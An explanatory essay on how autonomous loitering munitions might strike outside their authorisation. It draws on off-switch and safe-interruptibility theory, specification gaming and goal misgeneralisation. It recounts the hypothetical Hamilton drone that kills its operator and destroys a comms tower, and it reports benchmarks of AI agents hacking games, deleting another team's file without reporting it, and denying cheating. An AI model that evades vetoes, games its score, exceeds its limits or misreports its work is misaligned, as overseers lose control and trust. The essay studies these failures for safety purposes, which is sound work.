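# Loitering munitions, no-strike zones and ceasefires: keeping an autonomous weapon within its authorisation

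## What a loitering munition is authorised to do

A loitering munition is an uncrewed weapon that stays in the air over an area until it or an operator finds a target, then destroys itself by striking the target. Newspapers often call it a kamikaze or suicide drone. Engineers developed the first ones in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, whose crews could switch them off and move away before an ordinary strike arrived. Manufacturers now sell versions that fit in a backpack and versions that fly for hours, and armies use them against vehicles, artillery and people. Many strike only what an operator selects on a screen. Some can select a target themselves, so a commander has to decide before launch what the weapon may attack, without being sure that the limits will hold once it is beyond the commander's control. Its authorisation consists of these limits on which targets it may attack,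 where, when, how many, and under what conditions.

### Between a missile and a drone

A loitering munition differs from a missile mostly in how long it can fly before it strikes. Kelsey Atherton's Brookings article *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons built to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. HARM, a homing missile, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles. An operator generally fires the missile at a particular radar, but may launch the munition knowing only that a radar is likely to appear. The situation on the ground can then have over thirty times as long to change before the strike.

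A reusable armed drone can also loiter, often for longer, but it releases its weapons and flies home. A loitering munition is itself the weapon, so it can strike only once, though some models can land and fly again if they find no target. The distinction is unclear in practice because almost any drone carrying explosives can crash into a target.

Atherton also likens the anti-radar type to an airborne mine, an explosive that someone places in an environment and that goes off when its sensors detect certain characteristics. The comparison works well for the trigger but less well for persistence, because a landmine can stay active for decades, while a loitering munition lasts only until its fuel runs out.

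### Who selects the target

Loitering munitions operate under one of three forms of control. With a human "in the loop", an operator must approve each strike. With a human "on the loop", the munition strikes unless an operator vetoes it. With a human "out of the loop", the munition selects targets alone by matching what its sensors detect against a target profile, a description that people set in advance, such as the signal of one type of radar or the shape of one type of vehicle.

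If the radio link drops, the operator can no longer veto an attack, so a munition that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead, whereas one that needs approval will not. Atherton points out that these weapons are most useful where communications fail, which gives militaries a reason to do without the operator.

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. This excludes weapons that need an operator's approval to engage, but expressly includes those that an operator can override. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it among governments, the Red Cross and campaigners. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human wrote its target profile. Government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain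 Conventional Weapons (CCW) made that explicit in their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that all 128 states in the convention agreed on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026.

Lundgren and Wood criticise the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that can select and engage targets, in two ways that bear on strikes gone wrong. Read strictly, the word "can" excludes a weapon that has broken down, so a rule using this definition would stop applying when people would most want it to apply. They would add "if properly functioning". They also think the standard definition covers too much, from landmines to missile interceptors, and would rather describe autonomy function by function. They worry much less about a munition that follows a vehicle an operator has chosen than about one that finds the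 vehicle by itself, and a single munition could do both in one flight.

### The parts of an authorisation

In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS said states should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that a system can undertake on its own. The group's 2023 report already included the first three, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group also asked for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, and said no system should significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning in flight.

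None of this is binding. Austria complained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript that a few delegations had forced late deletions from the final text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in November that the states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The draft's four limits are still a good way to break down an authorisation, but they need to be supplemented with conditions that can end the authority early. Above all, these include a ceasefire, which is an agreed or declared halt to attacks from a stated time and often in a stated area.

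In a hypothetical mission, a munition with two hours of endurance may attack one class of military vehicle inside a 10 by 10 km box. The box contains a hospital, and the munition may not attack anything within 500 m of it. The munition may engage only once, and its authority ends at 18:00.

| Limit | In the example | What the munition needs in order to keep to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target class | One class of military vehicle | Sensors and software that tell this class from everything else |
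| Area | The box, minus the hospital circle | Its own position, the target's position and a correct map |
| Time | Until 18:00 | A correct clock |
| Number | One engagement | Alone, nothing; in a group, news of what the others have struck |
| Conditions | No ceasefire in force | A message from outside |

A loitering munition can check limits on time and place by comparing numbers, but it can recognise a vehicle only with some probability. A camera cannot reliably detect a ceasefire, so somebody has to send word of it.

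If the crew launches after 16:00, the munition will still have fuel when its authority ends at 18:00, and it will then be armed and in the air with no permission to attack. At about 190 km/h, the average speed implied by Atherton's figures for Harpy, it would cross the box in roughly three minutes and the hospital circle in under twenty seconds. The circle takes up less than one per cent of the box. If vehicles were spread evenly, even a munition with no record of the hospital would make no strike inside the circle on the great majority of missions, so a few dozen flights without such a strike would be weak evidence that the limit works.

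### No-strike lists and the people who keep them

The no-strike zone around the hospital begins as an entry in a database. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction since replaced by a newer edition, describes how such a database works.

A no-strike list names places and objects that forces may not attack, because the law protects them or because an attack would damage relations with allies or the local population. The most sensitive category includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, and dams whose breach would flood civilian areas. Housing, markets, power and water utilities and food stores are in a less sensitive category. The commanders responsible for each region must also keep a restricted target list of valid military targets that may not be attacked by certain means, perhaps because the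 staff would lose a source of intelligence or the attack would pollute a river. A no-strike entry is therefore easy to turn into an instruction for a machine (never attack this), whereas a restricted target comes with qualifications and sometimes the name of the officer who has to approve the attack.

Intelligence agencies, the armed services, other government departments and coalition partners nominate entries for the no-strike list. Analysts verify the entries, and the Defense Intelligence Agency checks the database for errors. The regional commander approves the list, should appoint one coordinator to manage it, and must circulate it to every level below. If a site is at risk, the command may list it before verifying it. The Joint Chiefs warn that slow circulation of changes raises the risk of unintended damage, and they require staff to check each target against the latest list before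 an attack.

The agency looks for mundane errors: one site listed under several names, a wrong category code, or coordinates that mark the centre of a city. Any of these could leave a site unprotected by the circle in the example. If a hospital is listed at city-centre coordinates, its 500 m circle covers the wrong streets. The information can also be out of date, since a field clinic can open in an afternoon. The Joint Chiefs want the imagery behind an estimate of civilian damage to be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests a change.

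Protection can also lapse. A school where fighters store weapons becomes a lawful target, but the command normally has to move it from the no-strike list to a target list before anyone attacks. The two exceptions, which both require someone's judgement at the time, are urgent strikes where intelligence confirms the military use and cases where troops are under fire from the site.

A no-strike zone, an area on the map inside which a weapon may not attack, is cruder than a no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs do not forbid attacks near a listed site; a commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. NATO (2016), in its targeting doctrine, asks for "particular care" with targets near listed entities (the United States entered a reservation to that paragraph, arguing that it confused two legal principles). Operators cannot load particular care into a munition, so they load a radius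 instead. A 500 m radius will block some attacks at 450 m that a commander would have approved, and permit some at 550 m that the same commander would have stopped, for example because a line of ambulances was on the road.

The rules of engagement rank above the lists. They are orders from political and military leaders that set out when and against what their militaries may use force. In the American system, the president or the secretary of defense can change the no-strike categories, and the rules for each operation determine whether forces may attack a site with both civilian and military uses. A ceasefire would presumably also reach a unit as a new order from above.

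### Four ways of striking outside the authorisation

Suppose the example munition hits something it had no authority to hit. There are at least four quite different explanations.

The munition may have acted on wrong information. Its software classifies a farm lorry as a military vehicle, or a navigation fault shifts its computed position by 600 m, so that a vehicle parked beside the hospital appears to be outside the circle. Atherton describes how errors can occur at any step: a camera falters in unusual weather, an algorithm mislabels what the camera recorded, or the steering program miscalculates a distance. The task itself was sound, and the munition would have kept to it with better information.

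The munition may also have followed a badly written task. "Authority ends at 18:00" does not specify whether the munition must hit the target by then or only select it. A munition that starts its dive ten seconds before the hour may well hit after it. The box is ambiguous too, because a planner could apply the limit to the munition's position or to the vehicle's, and a munition just inside the edge can reach a vehicle just beyond it. "One class of military vehicle" includes one that medics have turned into an ambulance. AI researchers use the term specification gaming for the more inventive cases, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a task in a way its author did not intend.

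The munition's control software may also have learned a goal that differs from its task. For example, developers might train it in simulation and reward it for hits. If a suitable vehicle turns up inside the box before the fuel gets low in every training run, software that has learned to strike this class of vehicle inside the box scores as well as software that has learned to strike one anywhere before the fuel runs out. On the real mission the box is empty, and at 17:50 the munition crosses the boundary towards vehicles that it detected earlier on the far side. It does this even though its position is accurate, it has classified the vehicles correctly, and the written task plainly ruled this out. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the intended one in a new case.

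This is the only explanation in which an AI "pursues" unauthorised targets in the strong sense, with the software steering towards them on accurate information. It requires a learned component that controls where the munition goes and what it attacks, so it applies much less to a munition in which a trained recogniser feeds hand-written rules. If such a recogniser has learned a misleading cue, such as tracks in the mud instead of the vehicle that made them, the resulting mistake is probably a factual error, though the boundary is debatable.

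The remaining possibility is that the authorisation changes after launch and the update doesn't reach the munition. For example, a munition takes off at 16:00, and the parties then announce a ceasefire from 17:00. The radio link is down, so at 17:20 the munition strikes a vehicle of the permitted class in the permitted area, forty minutes before its programmed time limit. The strike is within every limit stored on board but violates the ceasefire. The same problem arises if staff add a new clinic to the no-strike list at 16:30. The American rule about checking the latest list assumes that a person does so shortly before the attack. A munition that selects its own targets can only use the list its crew loaded before launch, unless an update gets through.

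All of these failures leave the same wreckage, but investigators can try to tell them apart by asking what would have prevented the strike. More accurate data would have prevented the factual error, a more careful order would have prevented the literal reading, and a delivered message would have prevented the strike after the ceasefire. None of these corrections would have stopped the munition that had learned the wrong goal. Investigators need the order, the version of the list on board, and a log of what the munition detected and computed. If the munition destroys itself on impact, the log is usually lost unless it was transmitted in flight.

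## The theory of how a strike task can be misread

A munition can attack something it had no authority to attack even when its sensors, clock and navigation all work perfectly. This can happen because someone wrote the task badly or because the software learned something other than the task. The theory of both failures comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers train software by trial and error and score each attempt. The theory mostly concerns software that picks whichever action has the highest expected score. It can show that, on certain assumptions, such software would score more by breaking a limit, but not how often a real weapon would do it.

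### A penalty works as a price

Suppose developers award 10 points for a correct strike and subtract 50 for a strike on a protected object, such as an ambulance. Holding fire scores 0. The munition finds a vehicle, and its software puts the chance that the vehicle is protected at 15%. On average, striking is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 8.5 − 7.5 = 1

One is more than zero, so the system strikes, without any malfunction. The developers meant the 50 points as a prohibition, but in the sum they are only a deduction, which a large enough chance of gain outweighs.

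If a correct strike is worth V and the penalty is C, the system strikes whenever the chance that the object is protected is below V / (V + C). Here V is 10 and C is 50, so the threshold is about 17%, which nobody wrote down or approved. The developers could lower it to 1% by raising the penalty to 990, but only for as long as a correct strike stays worth 10. If a commander marks one target as especially important and raises its value to 100, the system will strike at a risk of up to about 9% under the penalty of 990, and up to two in three under the original penalty of 50.

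A hard constraint rules out an action however large the gain. The rule "Do not strike if the chance that the object is protected exceeds 1%" forbids a strike when that chance is 15%, even if the target is worth a million points.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same criticism of machine learning in general. A penalty sets how much weight training gives to a limit relative to performance, but developers find out only after training how well the model complies. In one case replicated in the paper, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a neural network's parameters, as required, without removing far more.

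Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. In their example, the goal is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε that is less than 1. The best permitted answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If developers instead minimise cos x + c sin x, any penalty c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit as badly as possible, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which makes cos x as large as possible. A yes-or-no decision about one strike is simpler, and a penalty of 990 would reproduce the 1% rule exactly if the value of targets never changed. The problem arises when developers rely on a penalty to shape everything that a learned controller does in flight.

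Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties also make it easier to relax a limit unnoticed. If a team changes a stated limit from 1% to 3%, somebody has to defend the change. In the strike example, cutting the penalty from 990 to about 320 has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

They accept that penalties suit softer preferences (for a munition, saving fuel would be one), and that software which meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. A 1% limit also depends on the estimate it is applied to. If the recogniser puts the probability of an ambulance at 0.5% when the right figure is 15%, the strike still meets the constraint. The limit also applies to each strike separately, so a hundred strikes at 1% each would hit one protected object on average.

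### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* mentions a harmless case of specification gaming, in which a program learned to pause a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Training software on a score for targets destroyed can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the simulator subtracts 50 points only for damage to objects on its no-strike list. A strike beside a clinic missing from the list then loses no points, and if suitable vehicles often park outside clinics, the software may learn to favour the streets around unlisted clinics. It might also favour wrecks, which don't move and can still look like the right class of vehicle.

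A less obvious case is a standard of proof that falls as the battery runs down. The worked example gave holding fire a value of 0, but early in a flight the munition may still find a better target. If that prospect makes holding fire worth 4 points, the system strikes only when 10 − 60p is more than 4, where p is the chance that the vehicle is protected. It therefore accepts a risk of up to 10% and leaves the 15% vehicle alone. As the battery runs down, the value of waiting falls to 0 and the accepted risk rises back to 17%, or to 25% if the developers also subtract 5 points for a munition that comes down unused. The system then strikes the 15% vehicle in the last minutes of the flight after passing over it an hour earlier, although it has no new information about it. The author of the task presumably wanted one standard of proof for the whole flight but never put that into the score. A hard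 constraint of 1% would stay the same throughout the flight.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is exactly right, as with the munition that left its empty box at 17:50. Software could also learn a faulty proxy for "hostile". If hostile vehicles drive towards the front line in every training run and civilian ones drive away from it, software that attacks whatever approaches the front would get a perfect score. In the field, it would also attack ambulances driving to the front to collect the wounded. Researchers call this kind of difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

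The developers might instead have written "approaching the front" into the score as their definition of hostile. The weapon would still strike the same ambulance, but the fault would be in the specification. To tell the two faults apart, they could grade the strike with the score they used in training. A high mark would mean that the score is wrong and they have to rewrite it. A low mark would mean that the software has learned something other than what the score rewards, so a better score would not help. They would need training cases in which some hostile vehicles drive away from the front and some civilian ones drive towards it.

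A hard constraint protects against a wrongly learned goal only if something other than the learned software enforces it. If the controller learned to avoid the hospital circle in the same training runs as its goal, that behaviour could also fail outside training. The usual proposal is a run-time monitor, a simple, separately tested component that watches the controller and overrides it before it breaks a limit.

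### The off-switch game

So far the system has decided alone. An operator who can refuse an action changes the system's calculation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a score-maximising machine would have a reason to let a human stop it. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human, which only the human knows.

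The vehicle in the earlier example has a 15% chance of being protected. If the operator can tell whether it is, a request for approval has an 85% chance of leading to a strike worth 10 and a 15% chance of leading to a refusal worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 8.5 on average, compared with 1 for striking without asking. The difference of 7.5 is the expected damage, 0.15 × 50, that the operator's refusals prevent.

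Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a human who always chooses correctly. The robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit when the action is good (8.5 here) and the expected harm when it is bad (7.5). Neither can be negative, so waiting never leaves the robot worse off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. The result depends on the robot treating a refusal as evidence that the action was wrong. A robot that models the human as a random event, like lightning, learns nothing from being switched off and never does better by waiting.

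Radio links can fail. Let q be the chance that the link fails, and let silence mean no strike. Asking is then worth (1 − q) × 8.5, which drops below 1, the value of striking without asking, when q exceeds about 0.88. If the system has already detected that the link is down, q is 1 and asking is worth nothing, so a system that follows the score strikes on its own. If silence meant permission, asking would be worth 8.5 − 7.5q, which never falls below 1. The system would then always have a reason to ask, but with a dead link it would hit a protected object 15% of the time. Treating silence as refusal therefore spares the ambulance when the radio fails, but also gives a system that maximises its score a reason to bypass the operator. Designers can avoid this by making approval a hard constraint, so that the system never compares the value of an unapproved strike (1) with that of not striking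 (0).

The threshold is as high as 88% only because the system is so unsure about this vehicle. The table repeats the calculation for more confident systems. Its last column assumes a working link and an operator who is as likely to approve a strike on a protected object as to refuse one on a valid target.

| Estimated chance the vehicle is protected | Value of striking without asking | Value of asking | Link failure rate above which striking scores more | Operator error rate above which striking scores more |
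| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1.0 | 8.5 | 88% | 47% |
| 5% | 7.0 | 9.5 | 26% | 21% |
| 2% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10% | 9% |

If the estimated risk is 2%, a link that fails one time in nine is enough to make asking the operator the worse choice. The system makes these estimates itself, so an overconfident recogniser removes the reason to ask even when the operator would have caught the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but that developers can't fix this by making it as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is of little use.

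### Objections to the off-switch result

The proof assumes that there is a single decision, that the human knows the true value and chooses by it, that asking the human has no downside, and that the robot maximises expected value with a correct model of what its score means. It also assumes that only the human can provide further information, whereas a munition that could resolve its uncertainty by flying past again would need the operator less. Critics have challenged most of these assumptions, and several of their points apply directly to a weapon on a poor radio link.

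The first worry was the human's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised it themselves, noting that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the analysis to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proved that when the human can make errors, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. If a recogniser output "military vehicle" without a probability, a planning system would have no reason to ask anyone.

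Noise in the channel has the same effect as operator error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The difference is so small that the assistant would do better not to ask if it misheard the answer, in either direction, slightly more than 1% of the time. Neth also questions whether a machine would value learning at all. A system whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid information because the information might mislead it, even though such a rule sounds attractive in a weapon.

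Questions also take time, and a vehicle can drive away while the operator looks at a picture. Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the off-switch game's result can break down if feedback carries a penalty, if the human makes mistakes, or if the game is repeated. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve preferences that it has to infer. In the strike example, a delay would have to lose more than 7.5 points to outweigh the benefit of asking at an estimated risk of 15%, but only more than 1 point at 2%.

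*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) raises the objection that seems hardest to solve through engineering. In its model, the human and the machine see different things. For example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, while the assistant knows which version the deletion code works with. The payoffs are as follows, with 0 if the code does not run.

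| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

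A munition and its operator are in a similar position when the camera has a clear view of the vehicle and only the operator knows about a new clinic or a ceasefire. Garber and colleagues show that if the machine can pass on everything it observes, the human can safely make every decision. But partly improving communication, or giving the human more information, can make the machine defer less. That would be a fault in a weapon whose orders require approval, even though, by the model's measure, the human is better off on average when the machine acts alone in these cases.

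The machine's model of its own reward may also be wrong. In Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programmer's sign error in that model is enough to make the machine ignore a shutdown command. *New paper*, a note on this result from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small verified module works. The off-switch result, by contrast, requires an entire set of beliefs about human preferences to be right. The module seems better suited to munitions because engineers can test it without knowing what the rest of the software has learned.

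Groups are a further difficulty. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) first derive a threshold for one agent. If its belief about the value of acting follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits for approval only while the size of μ is at most σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the human is. They then consider two agents. If the value of both acting is the sum of the separate values, agents that wait when alone also wait as a pair. In several cases where the values don't add up this way, agents that would each have waited alone stop waiting. When two munitions find the same vehicle, the values of their strikes don't add up, because the second can't destroy it again.

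### Interruptions that a system learns from

The off-switch game models a single choice, while Orseau and Armstrong study repeated human interruptions over many training runs. Their robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The developers wanted it to prioritise the outdoor work, but the interruptions reduce the average reward for that work to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside. Similarly, if supervisors often abort simulated attacks near a hospital, a munition's software might learn to keep away from the hospital, which would be welcome, but it might also learn to attack faster, before the abort arrives.

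Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and having the robot learn as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some methods already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action using the best action available next, whatever the robot then does, so forced actions don't distort what it learns in the long run. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually follows, including any that the supervisor forced, and so learns to work around the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa fixes this, which is to update using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether developers can make every learning method safe in this way.

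The proofs hold only if the score is correct and the software has unlimited time to learn, and they concern software that is still learning. A munition whose software stays fixed in flight would therefore benefit from them only during training. None of this can help if the abort signal never arrives.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for later work, and suggests that they may need a completely different solution. The robot should ideally prepare for such a shutdown so that its task suffers as little as possible. In a munition, that preparation is dangerous. If a ceasefire is due at 17:00, waiting loses its value as the hour approaches, just as it does when the battery runs down, so a munition that maximises its score will accept at 16:59 a strike that it declined at 16:00. Expiring authority, which lapses at a set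 time if nobody renews it, creates the same incentive unless the standard of proof is a hard constraint.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known illustration of these ideas is a simulated test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023, according to PolitiFact. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's summary of the talk. In Hamilton's account, an AI-enabled drone had the task of destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused a strike it killed the operator, who was "keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing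 the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

By 2 June Hamilton had told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that "this is a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

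The scenario is therefore no evidence that any drone has behaved like this, or would. It is a better illustration than its reputation suggests, because it is the off-switch game without the uncertainty. The drone earns points for destroying a site whether or not the operator wanted it destroyed, so a refusal carries no information and only lowers its score. Clark (2026) makes the general point in *The Veto Variable* that if a system treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled, a human veto lowers its expected success whatever the goal is.

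The story works only if the drone may strike unless the operator refuses. If it needed a "go" before each strike, killing the operator or cutting the link would have left it unable to get one. In the summary, the operator both approves and refuses strikes, so it is unclear which rule Hamilton had in mind. The drone would also need a way to find these tactics, either by planning or by stumbling on them in a simulator that modelled the operator and the tower as things it could attack.

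The War Zone asked why the drone would only "lose points" for attacking its own side when its makers could have blocked such attacks, for instance by geofencing, which confines a system to set areas on a map. That is the right question, but a hard ban on attacking the operator would also have left the tower exposed. In the story, the penalty stopped the drone from killing the operator, but the trainers had set no penalty for attacking the tower. A rule permitting attacks only on missile sites would have protected both, along with anything else the trainers had overlooked, though it would still have depended on the drone recognising a missile site.

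Hamilton's claim that the outcome is plausible needs more support than he gave it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for expecting machines to resist shutdown leaves out necessary assumptions. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because staying on would help with one of them. Researchers have since measured how AI agents behave when a shutdown would interrupt their task, and those experiments are much better evidence than Hamilton's story.

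### Invented scenarios in the technical-risks paper

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies many of the same ideas to weapons. The white paper responds to the September 2024 version of the draft text under discussion in Geneva. It lists nine risks and illustrates six of them with short hypothetical scenarios. It reports no experiments.

The scenarios vary in quality. In one, a system tasked with reducing enemy presence measures it by the sound of gunfire and ends up attacking construction sites and fireworks. This is a clear case of specification gaming, because the proxy and the way it fails are both easy to identify. In the scenario for goal misgeneralisation, a surveillance drone starts tracking aid convoys because it interprets them as suspicious. This could just as well be a classification error, and the scenario doesn't include enough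 detail to distinguish the two. In another, a system adapts during a conflict until it is attacking bridges and power plants. The December 2025 draft would already rule this out on paper, because it says that no system should significantly change its mission parameters without a human.

In the scenario closest to a ceasefire, commanders recall a unit as the situation calms down, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its order to "defend at all costs" and continues its mission. This assumes that the software weighs the recall against its mission. If a separate component carried out the recall, as with MIRI's small verified module, the software's interpretation of its orders would not affect the recall.

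In their strongest passage, which has no scenario attached, Colijn and Podar warn that a recogniser loses accuracy as a war changes around it, for example when soldiers change their uniforms. This can happen without any planning or hidden goals if a weapon stays in service after its training data is out of date. Their conclusion that people "can't reliably control" autonomous weapons goes well beyond what six invented cases can support. Testers could still use the list to decide what to look for.

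### Munitions that match profiles and do not plan

The main objection to this theory is that most loitering munitions match profiles and do not plan. A munition like Harpy searches for a type of radar signal and dives on the source. It has no model of its operator and doesn't compare the value of asking with the value of acting. Clark states that the veto argument covers only goal-directed systems, meaning those that behave as if they were pursuing an objective. Neth concedes that nothing in current AI designs, such as the transformer architecture behind large language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these proofs.

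For such munitions, the objection succeeds against the more dramatic part of the theory, because a profile-matcher will not attack its operator or cut its own radio link to avoid a refusal. Even on Clark's account, a system has an incentive to weaken a veto only if it can do so without too great a loss. The off-switch game and the work on safe interruption are relevant to munitions with a learned controller that chooses where to fly and what to attack, and to developers considering building one.

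The arithmetic of the penalty still applies. Somebody has to decide how close a match must be before the munition strikes, and that threshold implies a penalty for wrong strikes, whether or not anyone calculates it. A designer who lets the munition strike at 85% confidence has in effect treated a wrong strike as between five and six times as bad as a correct one is good, a ratio few people would defend if the wrong strike hit an ambulance.

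A target profile is also a proxy for "lawful target within this authorisation". Like any proxy, it can go wrong if its features are poorly chosen or conditions change. This can happen even if the munition has no goals. Designers of even the simplest munition still have to choose what it does when no message arrives.

People on the ground also do some of the optimising. Suppose a team has to improve the hit rate in trials and finds that loosening the match threshold slightly works. This raises the tolerated risk to ambulances, even though nobody decided to accept more risk and the munition planned nothing. If the authorisation states a maximum risk, a reviewer can catch the change by checking the new threshold against that maximum.

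## Experiments with AI agents that were given limits

The theory explains why a system might break a limit, but only experiments can show how often that happens. Researchers give an AI agent a task and a restriction, run it many times and count the breaches. The first agents tested were simple game-players, but since 2025 most have been language models that write code and use computers. None controls a munition, although some of the tasks are close in logic to the example mission.

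### Game-playing agents before 2025

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

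In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal. In their training levels, a coin always lay at the far right. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did so less often when they had also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. This supports varying the training cases, for instance by including hostile vehicles that drive away from the front.

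Other researchers built benchmarks that count violations separately from success. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, in which simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals and touching a hazard counts as a violation. Agents trained on reward alone ignored the hazards. Methods that kept adjusting the penalty for violations during training held the average number of violations close to a set limit, but their agents earned less reward. The limit was an average of 25 violations per episode of 1,000 steps. An average limit is reasonable for a robot that bumps into things, but no commander would authorise a weapon under one, because it would allow some strikes on hospitals.

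### Cheating rates of current agents

A language model can break a limit on a task it has never trained on. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. According to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The models were told only to win, so the limit they broke was an unstated one that most people would have taken for granted.

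Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contains 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated most often, in 62.8% of runs, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

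Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times and counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared between teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

An average over scenarios can hide frequent cheating in one of them. A mean cheating rate of 0.8% could come from one scenario in which the agent cheats in a fifth of its runs and 24 in which it never cheats. A commander would need to know in which scenario the agent cheated, because the next mission might resemble it.

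The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses a definition of cheating that is closer to a breach of authorisation, covering any model that goes outside the scope of its task or takes an action the rules explicitly prohibit. All five leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Investigators should therefore trust a log of an agent's actions more than the agent's own account.

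AISI used a language model to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, and this is how it found the cheating. Because the monitor may have missed cases, AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks whose use a program can reliably detect.

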